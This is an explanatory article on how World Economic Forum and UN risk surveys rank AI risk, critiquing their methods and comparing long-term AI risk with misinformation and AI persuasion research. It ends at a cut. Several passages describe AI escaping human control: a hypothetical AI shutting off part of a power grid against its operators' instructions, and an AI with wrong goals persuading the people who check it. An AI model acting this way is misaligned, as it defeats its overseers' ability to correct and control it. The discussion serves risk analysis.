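# "AI at large": how global risk reports treat advanced AI as a long-term danger

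## What a global risk report measures and what it means by AI risk

Global risk reports compare dangers that could harm much of the world, such as war, pandemics, climate change and financial crises, so that governments and companies can decide what to prepare for. They began including artificial intelligence (AI) fairly recently. The best-known report comes from the World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based organisation that hosts the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. It appears each January, shortly before that meeting, and combines a survey with essays on selected themes.

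"AI at large" is one of those essays, section 2.7 of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The Forum treats six themes at length and groups this one with endangered infrastructure and quantum technology as a medium- to long-term concern. The essay is about what could go wrong as AI develops and people put it to new uses in labour markets, society and armed forces. "At large" can mean "in general" or "on the loose". Most of the essay is about the general spread of AI into work, private life and war, and a few paragraphs are about AI that has escaped human control.

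Survey respondents ranked AI 30th of 33 risks over two years and 5th over ten, a result that drew more attention than the accompanying essay. The respondents scored only the category, while the World Economic Forum's writers built the essay's scenarios, drawing on interviews, workshops and contributions from 161 people. A high score for AI therefore does not show that a respondent endorsed the scenarios in section 2.7, such as mass unemployment or an accidental war. The Forum also says in the preface that the report examines worst cases and does not make predictions.

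### The Forum's definitions

The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that "would negatively impact a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". It gives no figure for "significant". The definition also has no time limit, whereas the Forum's *Global Risks 2015* defined a global risk as something that could seriously harm several countries or industries within ten years. The time limit is now in the survey questions.

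The survey's AI category is "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies". Appendix A of the 2026 edition defines it as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities" on "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies". It explicitly includes generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code. The definition is broad, covering both deliberate attacks and honest mistakes. It includes harm to "individuals" and sets no minimum scale, so only the general definition of a global risk excludes small harms. The entry for frontier technologies gives examples, including brain-computer interfaces and quantum computing, but the AI entry names only generative AI, so each respondent had to decide which dangers to consider.

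The category is also narrower than it looks, because the Forum counts several harms that AI can cause under other headings. Misinformation and cyber insecurity each have their own entry, and the entry on unemployment explicitly includes workers displaced by automation. A respondent worried mainly about AI eliminating office jobs could therefore score AI high, unemployment high, or both. Much of the essay in section 2.7 is about jobs, so its subject does not quite match the survey category.

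### Three kinds of report

A **perception survey** ranks risks by what chosen respondents believe. The World Economic Forum asks its respondents to rate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, once over two years and once over ten, and takes a simple average of the answers. It no longer asks separately how probable each risk is. In 2015, it asked in one question how likely a risk was to occur within ten years and in another how large the impact would be if it did, and averaged the two sets of answers separately.

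The difference matters a good deal for AI. Suppose a respondent thinks an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening in the next decade and would be ruinous. If she takes "likely impact" to mean the impact if it happens, she answers 7. If she discounts for the small chance, she may well answer 2. Both are fair readings of the question, and we can't tell from the average which one respondents used. A survey like this is good evidence of what a group of well-placed people worry about, and because respondents get much the same question every year, it can also show changes in that worry. It can't provide a probability, and agreement among the respondents isn't independent confirmation, since many of them follow the same news.

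In an **expert synthesis**, a panel of specialists reviews the published evidence and reports what it supports, how strongly, and where researchers disagree. The familiar example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* credited that panel's scenarios with helping governments and companies agree on targets, and said that comparable work on the long-term path of transformative AI was at an early stage or did not exist. Panels on AI have since begun this work. Readers can trace a panel's claims to an experiment or data set and judge them for themselves. But nobody has observed the worst outcomes, so a panel can assess those only by weighing arguments, laboratory tests and analogies. The findings also rarely help a minister decide whether to spend more on AI risks than on flood defences,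 because the panels study only AI.

That comparison is the purpose of the **planner's assessment**, such as Britain's National Risk Register. Officials describe a specific bad event, usually a plausible worst case, and score its likelihood over a set period and its impact in deaths, money and disruption. This requires more precision than a survey, so officials cannot score "AI" until somebody specifies an event, including what happens and to whom. Assessors have long records of floods but none for most AI scenarios, so the likelihood scores for those scenarios are judgements expressed as numbers. The method is least suited to slow changes, which may not happen on any particular day.

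The World Economic Forum touched on this problem in 2023 when it separated risk from uncertainty, which it defined as knowledge so incomplete that nobody can scientifically quantify the likelihood. It advised shifting attention from probable outcomes to possible ones as uncertainty grows. This is sensible advice for drawing up scenarios but less helpful for dividing a budget, because the list of possible outcomes has no natural end.

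### When, how much and by what route

Reports on AI, whatever their method, tend to conflate when a harm occurs, how large it is and how it comes about. For example, a high ten-year rank could mean that respondents expect the harm to begin late, that they expect an existing harm to grow, or that they think other risks will ease. The rank does not show when in the decade the harm would occur, and a harm that comes early could still be large.

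The route to harm is the easiest of these to overlook, and remedies depend on it most. In *misuse*, someone uses AI to do damage on purpose. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a small group that designs a biological weapon with its help. In a *malfunction*, a system fails at the job its owners gave it, as when an automated early-warning system misreads a missile test and sets off an adversary's defences. *Change across society* can cause harm without an attacker or a fault. For example, firms that each replace some staff with software that works well could together produce mass unemployment.

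*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. This difficulty in regaining control distinguishes it from a malfunction. In 2015 the World Economic Forum used a 2012 trading error that nearly bankrupted the American firm Knight Capital to illustrate how programs can make millions of decisions before a person can react. That was a malfunction, because the firm's staff were able to stop the trading. In a loss of control, the means of stopping the system no longer work, or nobody is able to use them anymore.

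Even within this one route, the Forum has described two different risks. The 2015 edition relayed the view of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, that the core problem is matching the goals of AI to human goals. If people built machines cleverer than themselves and specified the goals slightly wrong, they might be unable to stop them. The 2026 essay puts more weight on a "creeping, structural shift of power from humans to AI", which requires no leap in capability and no single moment of failure. Evidence for one risk is not necessarily evidence for the other. For example, tests of whether a model resists shutdown are relevant to Russell's worry but reveal little about whether a government could run its tax office without AI in 2036.

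The survey does little to distinguish the routes. In autumn 2023 the Forum asked respondents who gave any risk the top score of 7 a follow-up question about which aspect concerned them, according to the method notes in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024). The method notes for 2026 list no such question. The essay does not separate the routes either, because it is arranged by areas of life. Its part on war covers misuse, malfunction and an arms race, which is strictly speaking neither.

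### Systemic risk, in two senses

In ordinary use, systemic risk is the risk that a failure will spread through connected systems. The standard example comes from banking. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, a large American money-market fund that held its debt could no longer repay savers in full. Savers then withdrew money from other funds, including ones with no Lehman debt, and companies that relied on those funds for short-term loans found it harder to borrow. By contrast, Knight Capital's losses in 2012 were largely confined to the firm itself.

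The World Economic Forum has this ordinary sense in mind when it argues that the potential for "cascading failures across interconnected domains" sets AI apart from earlier technologies. In such a cascade, workers lose their jobs and the strain passes to households and communities, and then to politics, where distrust makes the original problem harder to repair. Each step is plausible, but the links are much looser than those between banks, which are contracts that a regulator can inspect and add up. The Forum's map of how global risks connect is based on respondents' opinions about which risks would trigger which others. The claim that cascades are peculiar to AI is also hard to reconcile with *The Global Risks Report 2017*, in which the Forum suggested that much of the political turbulence of that time was a delayed effect of earlier waves of technology.

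The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives "systemic risk" a narrower legal meaning. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale from the model into the products and services that others build on it. The law uses the term to decide which companies have extra duties. Because the Act's definition depends first on how capable a model is, it could exclude a mediocre scoring program used by every lender in a country, which a bank regulator, concerned with who depends on whom, could consider a systemic risk.

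### How AI entered the Forum's list

The World Economic Forum's reports covered technology long before they listed AI as a separate risk. The 2006 report described a scenario in which the end of privacy weakened social cohesion, and gave it a likelihood below 1%. By 2017 the Forum was citing that scenario as an early example of concerns current at the time.

In the 2015 edition, the survey category "massive and widespread misuse of technologies" named AI as one of its four examples, alongside 3D printing, geo-engineering and synthetic biology. Because the category covered only misuse, respondents who feared an accident or a loss of control had no obvious place to record it, although the same edition discussed both in a full-page box on AI. The edition's chapter on emerging technologies also warned that some of the risks "could be existential", a passage that Cambridge University's Centre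 for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) highlighted at the time.

Two years later the Forum added a special set of questions on twelve emerging technologies. Its press release *Under-Employed, Under-Inclusive and Under Threat* (2017) reported that AI and robotics, treated as a single item, ranked first of the twelve for potential benefits, potential harm and need for better governance. These questions did cover likelihood. Across all twelve technologies, the average answers corresponded to a 55–75% chance of benefits and a 25–45% chance of negative consequences, according to the World Economic Forum. The edition also had a chapter on AI risk, which distinguished the narrow systems then in use from a general intelligence that did not yet exist.

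In the 2023 edition, the World Economic Forum still did not give AI a separate place in the main ranking. It listed AI under "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", with other examples that included the metaverse. By then, the wording covered unintended as well as intended harm. Misinformation became a separate category in that edition, a year before AI did.

The survey for the 2023 edition closed on 5 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the next survey, run in September and October 2023, the World Economic Forum separated AI from other frontier technologies. It gave no reason in its notes on the change, but the timing suggests that ChatGPT's release was a factor. Scores for AI alone go back only to the resulting edition, published in January 2024. A longer trend line would have to join them to scores for a category that AI shared with biotechnology and geo-engineering.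 The January 2024 edition also had a section called "AI in charge", the predecessor of "AI at large".

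## How the World Economic Forum and UN surveys rank AI

For its 2026 rankings, the World Economic Forum surveyed its own network of people in business, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302. It removed responses with no answers beyond the personal details, responses completed in under two minutes, and repeat submissions, which it traced through browser cookies and IP addresses.

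According to the World Economic Forum's published breakdown, 38% of respondents came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and about 10% each from governments and international organisations. Just over half were 50 or older. All respondents had equal weight, so a bank's risk officer would count as much on AI as a professor of computer science.

### From answers to ranks

The World Economic Forum's best-known rankings come from two survey questions. The first asked respondents which of 33 risks they thought most likely to "present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026", and the Forum counted the answers. The second covered the longer term and asked respondents to score the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, considering its effect on people, economies or environmental resources worldwide. The Forum then ranked the risks by their average score for each time horizon.

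Respondents had to give 66 scores to answer the severity question in full. Only 1,105 gave any, so nearly 200 people who helped choose the top risk for 2026 had no influence on the severity rankings. A separate question about consequences was answered by 934 respondents. For each of ten randomly assigned risks, they chose up to five other risks it was likely to trigger. The Forum uses these answers to map the connections between risks, leaving out links that fewer than a quarter of respondents chose.

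The World Economic Forum's ranking does not show how far apart the average severity scores are, and the differences are small. The chart of these scores runs only from about 2.5 to 6 and includes all 33 risks. If the risks were spread evenly over that range, neighbouring risks would be about a tenth of a point apart. If individual scores for a risk had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an ordinary amount of disagreement on a seven-point scale, the average from 1,105 randomly chosen people would have a margin of error of about 0.09 points either way (1.96 × 1.5 ÷ √1,105). Chance alone could then reverse the order of two neighbouring risks, even if the respondents were a random sample of some population, which they are not.

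### How AI can be both 8th and 30th

About 4% of respondents, or some 50 people, picked AI as the most likely source of a global crisis in 2026. This put AI in 8th place, up from outside the top ten a year earlier. But AI came 30th in the ranking of severity over two years. The difference comes mostly from how the rankings are calculated. Timing can't explain it, because the two-year period includes 2026.

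In a hypothetical group of 100 respondents, four think AI is the greatest danger of the coming year and give it a severity score of 7. The other 96 think it is a minor problem for now and give it a 3. AI's average is then (4 × 7 + 96 × 3) ÷ 100, or 3.16, which would put it near the bottom of the severity ranking. But its 4% share of first choices would be relatively high in this survey. Geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use tools such as sanctions and trade restrictions against rivals, received 18% and armed conflict between states 14%, but the risk in 11th place received only about 2%.

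Pollution shows the opposite pattern from AI. Only about 1% of respondents picked it for 2026, placing it 24th, but it ranked 9th for severity over two years. Many people consider pollution fairly serious, but very few expect it to cause this year's crisis. With AI, a small group is very worried about the near future and most respondents are not. AI's lead in eighth place is also narrow. Cyber insecurity came 9th with 3%, so perhaps a dozen people changing their answers would have reversed the two.

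The World Economic Forum suggests two reasons for the low two-year rank. Respondents may see AI's dangers as still fairly distant, which would mean they think governments have some time. Or they may see those dangers as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. In that case, they think the harm has already begun but recorded it under another heading, so 30th place understates their concern. The survey has no question that would separate the two groups.

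### The gap between 30th and 5th

AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, behind three environmental risks and misinformation. Both rankings come from the same survey, so the difference reflects the time horizon, not a change in opinion. The Indian Express mistakenly reported it as a rise in the ten-year ranking, writing that adverse outcomes from AI had "jumped from 30th to fifth in the 10-year outlook".

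The World Economic Forum's wording makes it easy to mistake a difference between time horizons for a change between years. The Forum calls AI the risk with "the largest rise in ranking over time", meaning from one horizon to the other. Its press notice for the 2026 edition added that "AI anxiety soars", which most readers would take to describe a change since the previous year.

The World Economic Forum's own severity rankings give little support to that line. Changes show up only when the same horizon is compared in successive years, and AI's ten-year rank rose from 6th in the 2025 edition to 5th in 2026. Even that rise may have nothing to do with AI, because natural resource shortages fell from 4th to 6th, and the two risks just below them, misinformation and AI, each moved up one place. AI's entry into the top ten for the year ahead is better evidence of growing worry, although it depends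 on the answers of about 50 people.

AI has the widest gap of any risk between its short-term and long-term rankings, at 25 places. Biodiversity loss is next at 24, rising from 26th to 2nd, and its severity score worsens more than any other risk's. Respondents generally expected the more distant future to be worse. Of the 33 risks, they expected only geoeconomic confrontation to ease over the decade.

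The same respondents were less pessimistic about technology as a whole than about the other groups of risks. For technology, 32% expected a calm or stable two years, and 18% a calm or stable decade. The World Economic Forum describes technology as the relative outlier over both periods. Fifth place for AI therefore doesn't mean that respondents expect technology in general to go badly.

### The survey of business leaders

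The World Economic Forum runs a second, much larger survey, in which over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies identify the most severe threats to their own country over the next two years. AI's 30th place in the other survey also covers a two-year horizon, but AI could rank quite differently in the two surveys.

Asking respondents to name the main threats, or to pick one risk for 2026, favours risks that a sizeable minority feels strongly about, while averaging their ratings favours risks that nearly everyone rates fairly high. The executives also each answer for one country, and AI could ruin an export industry that a small economy depends on, such as call centres, without causing what the Forum would count as a global crisis.

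### What the UN asks

The UN's newer survey, published in its first *Global Risk Report* (United Nations, 2024), gathered answers from over 1,100 people in 136 countries, including officials, company staff, academics and members of civil society. UN staff chose its 28 risks from more than 100 candidates found in over 40 existing risk reports. AI shares a category with other frontier technologies, while cybersecurity breakdown, misinformation and the concentration of power through technology each have their own.

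In the UN survey, respondents judge how likely each risk is and how severe it would be, and the UN combines the answers into an "importance" score. Separating the two questions removes the ambiguity in the Forum's question about "likely impact", but combining the answers brings part of the problem back. A likely but moderate risk can score the same as an unlikely but ruinous one, even though a government would prepare for them quite differently.

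The UN also asks when each risk will have a significant negative effect on a substantial part of humanity. In the 2024 data, 42% of those with an opinion on AI and frontier technologies chose the years 2025 to 2031, the highest share for any risk in that period. For misinformation, 84% said the harm was already happening. The answers on AI fit the Forum's results, in which AI ranks low over two years and high over ten, and they show the expected timing more precisely than a ten-year rank does. But the other 58% of respondents on AI were split between the present and the years after 2031.

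### AI in the UN's 2024 and 2026 results

AI ranked 17th of 28 risks for importance in 2024, with a score of 31.0. Inaction on climate change ranked first with 37.2, and a space-based event ranked last with 23.4. The twelve risks from 9th to 20th place all scored within three points of one another, so a small change of opinion can move a risk in this group several places. A new pandemic, for example, ranked 12th with 32.1, five places above AI but only 1.1 points ahead. That gap is almost the same as the 1.2 points between first and second place.

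Respondents gave about 1,300 answers for the second edition between 19 February and 24 April 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). The South Korean daily Segye Ilbo (2026) reports that AI ranked 12th, up five places, but the Indian Marathi-language daily Sakal's *तिसऱ्या महायुद्धाची भीती वाढतेय; युद्धापेक्षाही जगासमोर कोणते मोठे संकट?* (2026) puts it 11th. Twelfth is more likely, because all the changes that Segye Ilbo lists, for AI and for other risks, match the 2024 table. The scores were so close in 2024 that a difference of one place means little.

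A climb of five places does not establish the United Nations' claim that concern about AI and frontier technologies "rose sharply", though the UN has the underlying scores and may be right. In 2024, biological risks and new pandemics ranked 11th and 12th, above AI. Segye Ilbo reports that they ranked 19th and 20th two years later. That alone would have lifted AI from 17th to 15th, even if no respondent had become more worried about it. Respondents also came from more countries, 155 instead of 136, so some of AI's rise may reflect a change in who answered.

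The regional results are stronger evidence of a real change. In 2024 AI ranked among the ten most important risks in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia, but not in Europe and North America. It has since entered the top ten in Europe and North America, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026). Worry about AI and about the power of technology companies also grew in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, where it was already high.

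The table shows AI's place on the questions that allow a comparison over time. For preparedness, 28th is the worst place.

| Question | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum: severity over ten years | 6th | 6th | 5th |
| United Nations: importance | 17th | no survey | 12th (11th in one account) |
| United Nations: preparedness | 21st | no survey | 24th |

The first two rows can't be compared because the Forum ranks AI alone over a decade, while the UN scores the importance of AI and other technologies together, with no fixed horizon. The Forum's respondents rank AI 5th and other frontier technologies 25th over ten years. If the UN's respondents see a similar gap, rating the two together probably lowers AI's score.

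### Preparedness

The UN survey includes a question on preparedness that has no counterpart in the Forum's rankings. Respondents judge how well multilateral institutions, such as the UN and its agencies, can identify a risk, reduce it and limit the damage. In 2024 AI scored 4.1 overall, against an average of 4.3 for all 28 risks. Nearly all of the shortfall was in identification, where AI scored 4.2 against an average of 4.7. AI scored 4.0 for reducing the risk, against an average of 4.1, and matched the average for limiting damage. Respondents thought international bodies were not very capable of acting on AI or on the other risks, and were less capable of identifying AI risk than most others.

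By 2026 AI had slipped to 24th of 28 risks for preparedness, according to *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Other technological risks ranked about as low, with power concentration through technology 22nd, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geo-engineering disasters 27th. A low rank reflects only on international bodies, because the question leaves out national governments and companies, which control most of the practical means of making AI safer.

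In the 2024 edition of its survey, the United Nations identified 11 "Global Vulnerabilities", which it described as both very important and poorly prepared for. AI is on the list, although 16 risks scored higher for importance. The list leaves out large-scale war, although respondents rated it more important than biological risks, which are included, and both had a preparedness score of 4.3. The UN marked the vulnerable area by shading part of a chart, and risks near its edge were included or excluded by tiny margins. Two years later, war had risen from 10th to 4th place for importance, according to Segye Ilbo.

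### Whom the surveys ask, and about what

The Forum relies on people in its network who are willing to answer, because there is no list of the world's leaders and experts from which to draw a random sample. We can't tell whether those who ignored the questionnaire would have scored AI differently. Many respondents are experts in fields other than AI, and a specialist in sovereign debt, for example, has no special knowledge of whether AI systems will be controllable in 2036.

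Another problem with the UN survey is that its 2026 respondents included people who work in the UN system. They know its weaknesses at first hand, but they also have an interest in concluding that international institutions need more support. Hürriyet Daily News reported that 86% of all respondents considered funding for reducing and preventing risks inadequate. That may well be correct, but some of the respondents had an interest in saying so.

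The rankings also depend on how organisers divide risks into categories, especially when each respondent can pick only one. In the Forum's count for 2026, 7% of respondents picked misinformation, 4% AI and 3% cyber insecurity. A single category for digital technology might have collected all 14%, equal to armed conflict between states, which ranked second. Much misinformation has nothing to do with AI, so 14% would overstate concern about AI, but 4% may understate it. Average scores are less sensitive to how risks are divided, since a respondent can give high scores to several overlapping risks.

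### The record of perception surveys

The best-known test of these rankings came in early 2020. In the January edition, which looked ten years ahead, the Forum's respondents placed infectious diseases 10th for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. Within two months, the World Health Organization had declared Covid-19 a pandemic. The respondents were not badly wrong about how much damage a pandemic could do. A single event can't show whether they misjudged how soon to expect one or were unlucky, because a risk ranked outside the top ten can still occur.

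The Forum's current severity question no longer separates likelihood from impact, so it would not allow such a precise verdict. If AI causes a disaster before 2028, readers won't be able to tell from AI's 30th-place ranking whether respondents thought the disaster was unlikely or expected it to be mild.

The perceived importance of new pandemics and biological risks fell more than that of any other risk between the UN's two surveys. The UN links this to a shift of attention six years after Covid-19, but two years of fading memory did not make a new virus less likely. In the Forum's 2026 ranking, infectious diseases are 27th over two years and 22nd over ten.

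Other results move faster than the underlying dangers plausibly could. In the UN survey's ranking of how soon respondents expect each risk, large-scale war rose 16 places between 2024 and 2026, and Xinhua reports that biodiversity decline fell 17. There were reasons to revise views about war in those years, but species continued to disappear. The World Economic Forum reports that crime and illicit economic activity dropped 14 places in its ten-year ranking in a single year, though one year's news should matter little to a view of the whole decade. The Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) calls perceptions of economic risks over that period "erratic".

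AI's ten-year rank has been much more stable than these. Respondents may have a settled view of AI, or continued news coverage may have kept its rank stable over the three years in which the Forum has ranked it separately. A few years of less coverage would help show which explanation is right.

### Why measure perceptions at all

Both organisations are open about what they measure. The UN's 2026 report states that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk". In the first edition, the UN argued that technical assessments matter, but that what people in governments, companies and civil society believe decides which actions they will support. A minister who wants money for a danger that colleagues consider remote will probably not get it, however good the technical case. On this view, a perception survey is useful because it shows where support already exists and where somebody will have to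 build it.

The UN's response to its 2024 survey supports the argument. Misinformation stood out in the results as both important and badly prepared for, and Secretary-General António Guterres promised to immediately create a task team on risks to the information ecosystem. He also promised new procedures for responding to complex global shocks and a second survey, but made no separate commitment on AI, which ranked 17th. The survey was presumably not the only reason for these promises, but they matched its ranking of concerns.

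Using these rankings to guide funding is risky. If recent events shape the rankings, institutions will tend to prepare for the crisis they have just had. The UN's 2026 report partly recognises this problem. According to allAfrica, it warns that environmental risks lower down the list have become less visible, not less dangerous, and that issues that attract less attention often lose funding. Similarly, an official could take AI's 30th place in the two-year ranking as a reason to wait, when respondents may only have counted their worries about AI under misinformation or war.

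The preparedness scores are probably the most reliable part of either survey, because they concern institutions that exist now and that many respondents have dealt with. An official who has sat through technology negotiations knows how long specialists' warnings take to reach governments, but nobody has comparable experience of AI in 2036. The low score for spotting AI risks early is therefore a better guide to what international bodies should fix than AI's rank in the importance table.

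## How long-term AI risk differs from misinformation, and whether the two compete for attention

The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked misinformation far above AI as a risk over two years (2nd against 30th), but only one place above it over ten (4th against 5th). The misinformation category includes disinformation, which is false information spread on purpose. In the United Nations' 2024 data, 84% of respondents saw misinformation as a present harm, while 42% expected harm from AI and frontier technologies within seven years.

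The World Economic Forum suggested that respondents either consider AI's dangers distant or count them under risks such as misinformation and war. The second explanation has some support, because the Forum lists misinformation among the risks most closely associated with AI. If it is right, AI and misinformation partly describe the same problem. Some executives, though, clearly see AI as a near-term risk. In the Forum's survey of business leaders, which also looks two years ahead, AI was the top national risk in three countries and misinformation in four. Misinformation is still the more widespread worry, reaching the top ten in 67 of the 116 countries.

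### Four differences

Misinformation is easier to document than long-term AI risk. A journalist can download a fabricated video of a candidate, date it and trace who shared it, and the World Economic Forum names seven countries, including India, Ireland and Argentina, where such material circulated in recent elections. Nobody can collect examples of AI systems that have permanently escaped human control. But a fake video is evidence that someone tried to deceive people, not that the attempt caused harm. Much of the Forum's other evidence is about public concern, such as the 87% of people in the United Kingdom who are concerned that deepfakes could affect election results. That figure does not measure how many votes deepfakes have changed.

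Researchers can measure some of the harm from misinformation by exposing one group of people to a false claim and comparing them with a group that never saw it, but they can't run a similar trial on a government losing control of its AI systems. Measurement is still a weak point for misinformation. Respondents to the United Nations survey named gaps in data, accountability and communication among the main barriers to tackling it.

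False beliefs also seem to be reversible, at least one at a time. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Loss of control, by contrast, is defined partly by how hard it is to recover from. This is the best reason for treating the two risks differently, since a government can reasonably wait for evidence about a harm it can undo. But restoring a whole public's trust in evidence is probably much harder than correcting one person's belief about one conspiracy.

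The causes also differ. Disinformation usually has an author with a motive, such as a political campaign, a foreign intelligence service or a swindler, and a regulator can pursue the author and the platform that carried the message. Loss of control might have no culprit, since it could follow from a developer's honest mistake or from thousands of firms each handing a little more work to machines. Still, the same few companies strongly influence both. Costello and colleagues found that simply instructing the chatbots to give only accurate information greatly reduced their power to promote conspiracies, and that one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them.

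### How well does AI persuade?

The view that misinformation is the better-established danger assumes that misleading messages change what people think and do. AI makes such messages cheap to produce and lets a propagandist hold a conversation with each target. Two large experiments published in 2026 tested how much difference this makes, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their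 agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
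| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

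AI's advantage in persuasion came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

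Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. After four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The effects on policy opinions also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4,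 too small to distinguish from zero.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to daily life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were of similar size, an effect of 0.034 is hard to distinguish from no effect.

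The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, AI changed people's minds when they had a conversation designed to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have that conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere. Velez and colleagues let users decide whether to bring up the subject. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument.

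Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar point based on the lack of visible effects. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive models, so if persuasion in experiments carried over to real life, somebody should have noticed the results. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because covert operations try to stay hidden and an election result has many causes. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is stronger evidence, although it covered only one policy and a chatbot that waited for an opening to discuss it. A chatbot instructed to raise the subject itself might persuade more people, or it might annoy them enough that they leave.

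Persuasion also differs from misinformation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind with accurate statistics has not misinformed her. Some of the worst effects of misinformation don't require majority opinion to change. A rumour that sets off a riot needs only a few hundred believers, and neither experiment tested for such effects.

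The 84% of UN respondents therefore had good reason to think that false information is widespread, but the survey had asked about significant harm to a substantial part of humanity. For persuasion by AI, at least, researchers have not yet found harm on that scale outside experiments, and the total effect of misinformation is uncertain. Loss of control differs because it is uncertain whether it will happen at all, though few people doubt that the effect would be severe.

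### Where misinformation becomes a long-term risk

The World Economic Forum includes misinformation, which it calls "information chaos", in its long-term scenario for AI. In this scenario, deepfakes become so common within a decade that citizens can no longer tell truth from deception. Politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, and elections turn into disputes about whether the evidence is real.

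Governments would find it harder to regulate AI if misinformation were widespread. Suppose an AI system at a power company shuts off part of the grid against its operators' instructions. To respond, a legislature would have to accept the company's logs as genuine, trust the engineers who interpreted them and explain the danger to voters. Each step would be harder if half the public assumed the logs were fabricated. Misinformation could therefore prevent a response that would have stopped a worse accident, even though it did not cause the first one.

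*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives a general form of this argument. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. The paper proposes that existing AI systems can act as "risk factors", which make other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage without causing them directly. On this view, harm to public debate matters both for the people it affects now and for the decisions it makes worse later. The paper describes possible mechanisms but leaves estimating their likelihood to future work, so it does not show that the connection is strong.

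Persuasion also links the two risks. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI system with the wrong goals could use persuasion on the people whose job is to check it. Tadepalli describes this as a possible early stage of losing control, in which an AI that can't yet act in the world convinces humans to act for it. An experiment on voters may therefore also be evidence about whether an AI could persuade an auditor, although an auditor who expects manipulation is harder to persuade than a paid volunteer who doesn't.

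Specialists in AI risk do not clearly put either kind of concern first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24, the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities in AI models (21.6% each). The list counts disinformation and the loss of shared reality separately, although they could be seen as one concern.

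### The objection that talk of catastrophe is a distraction

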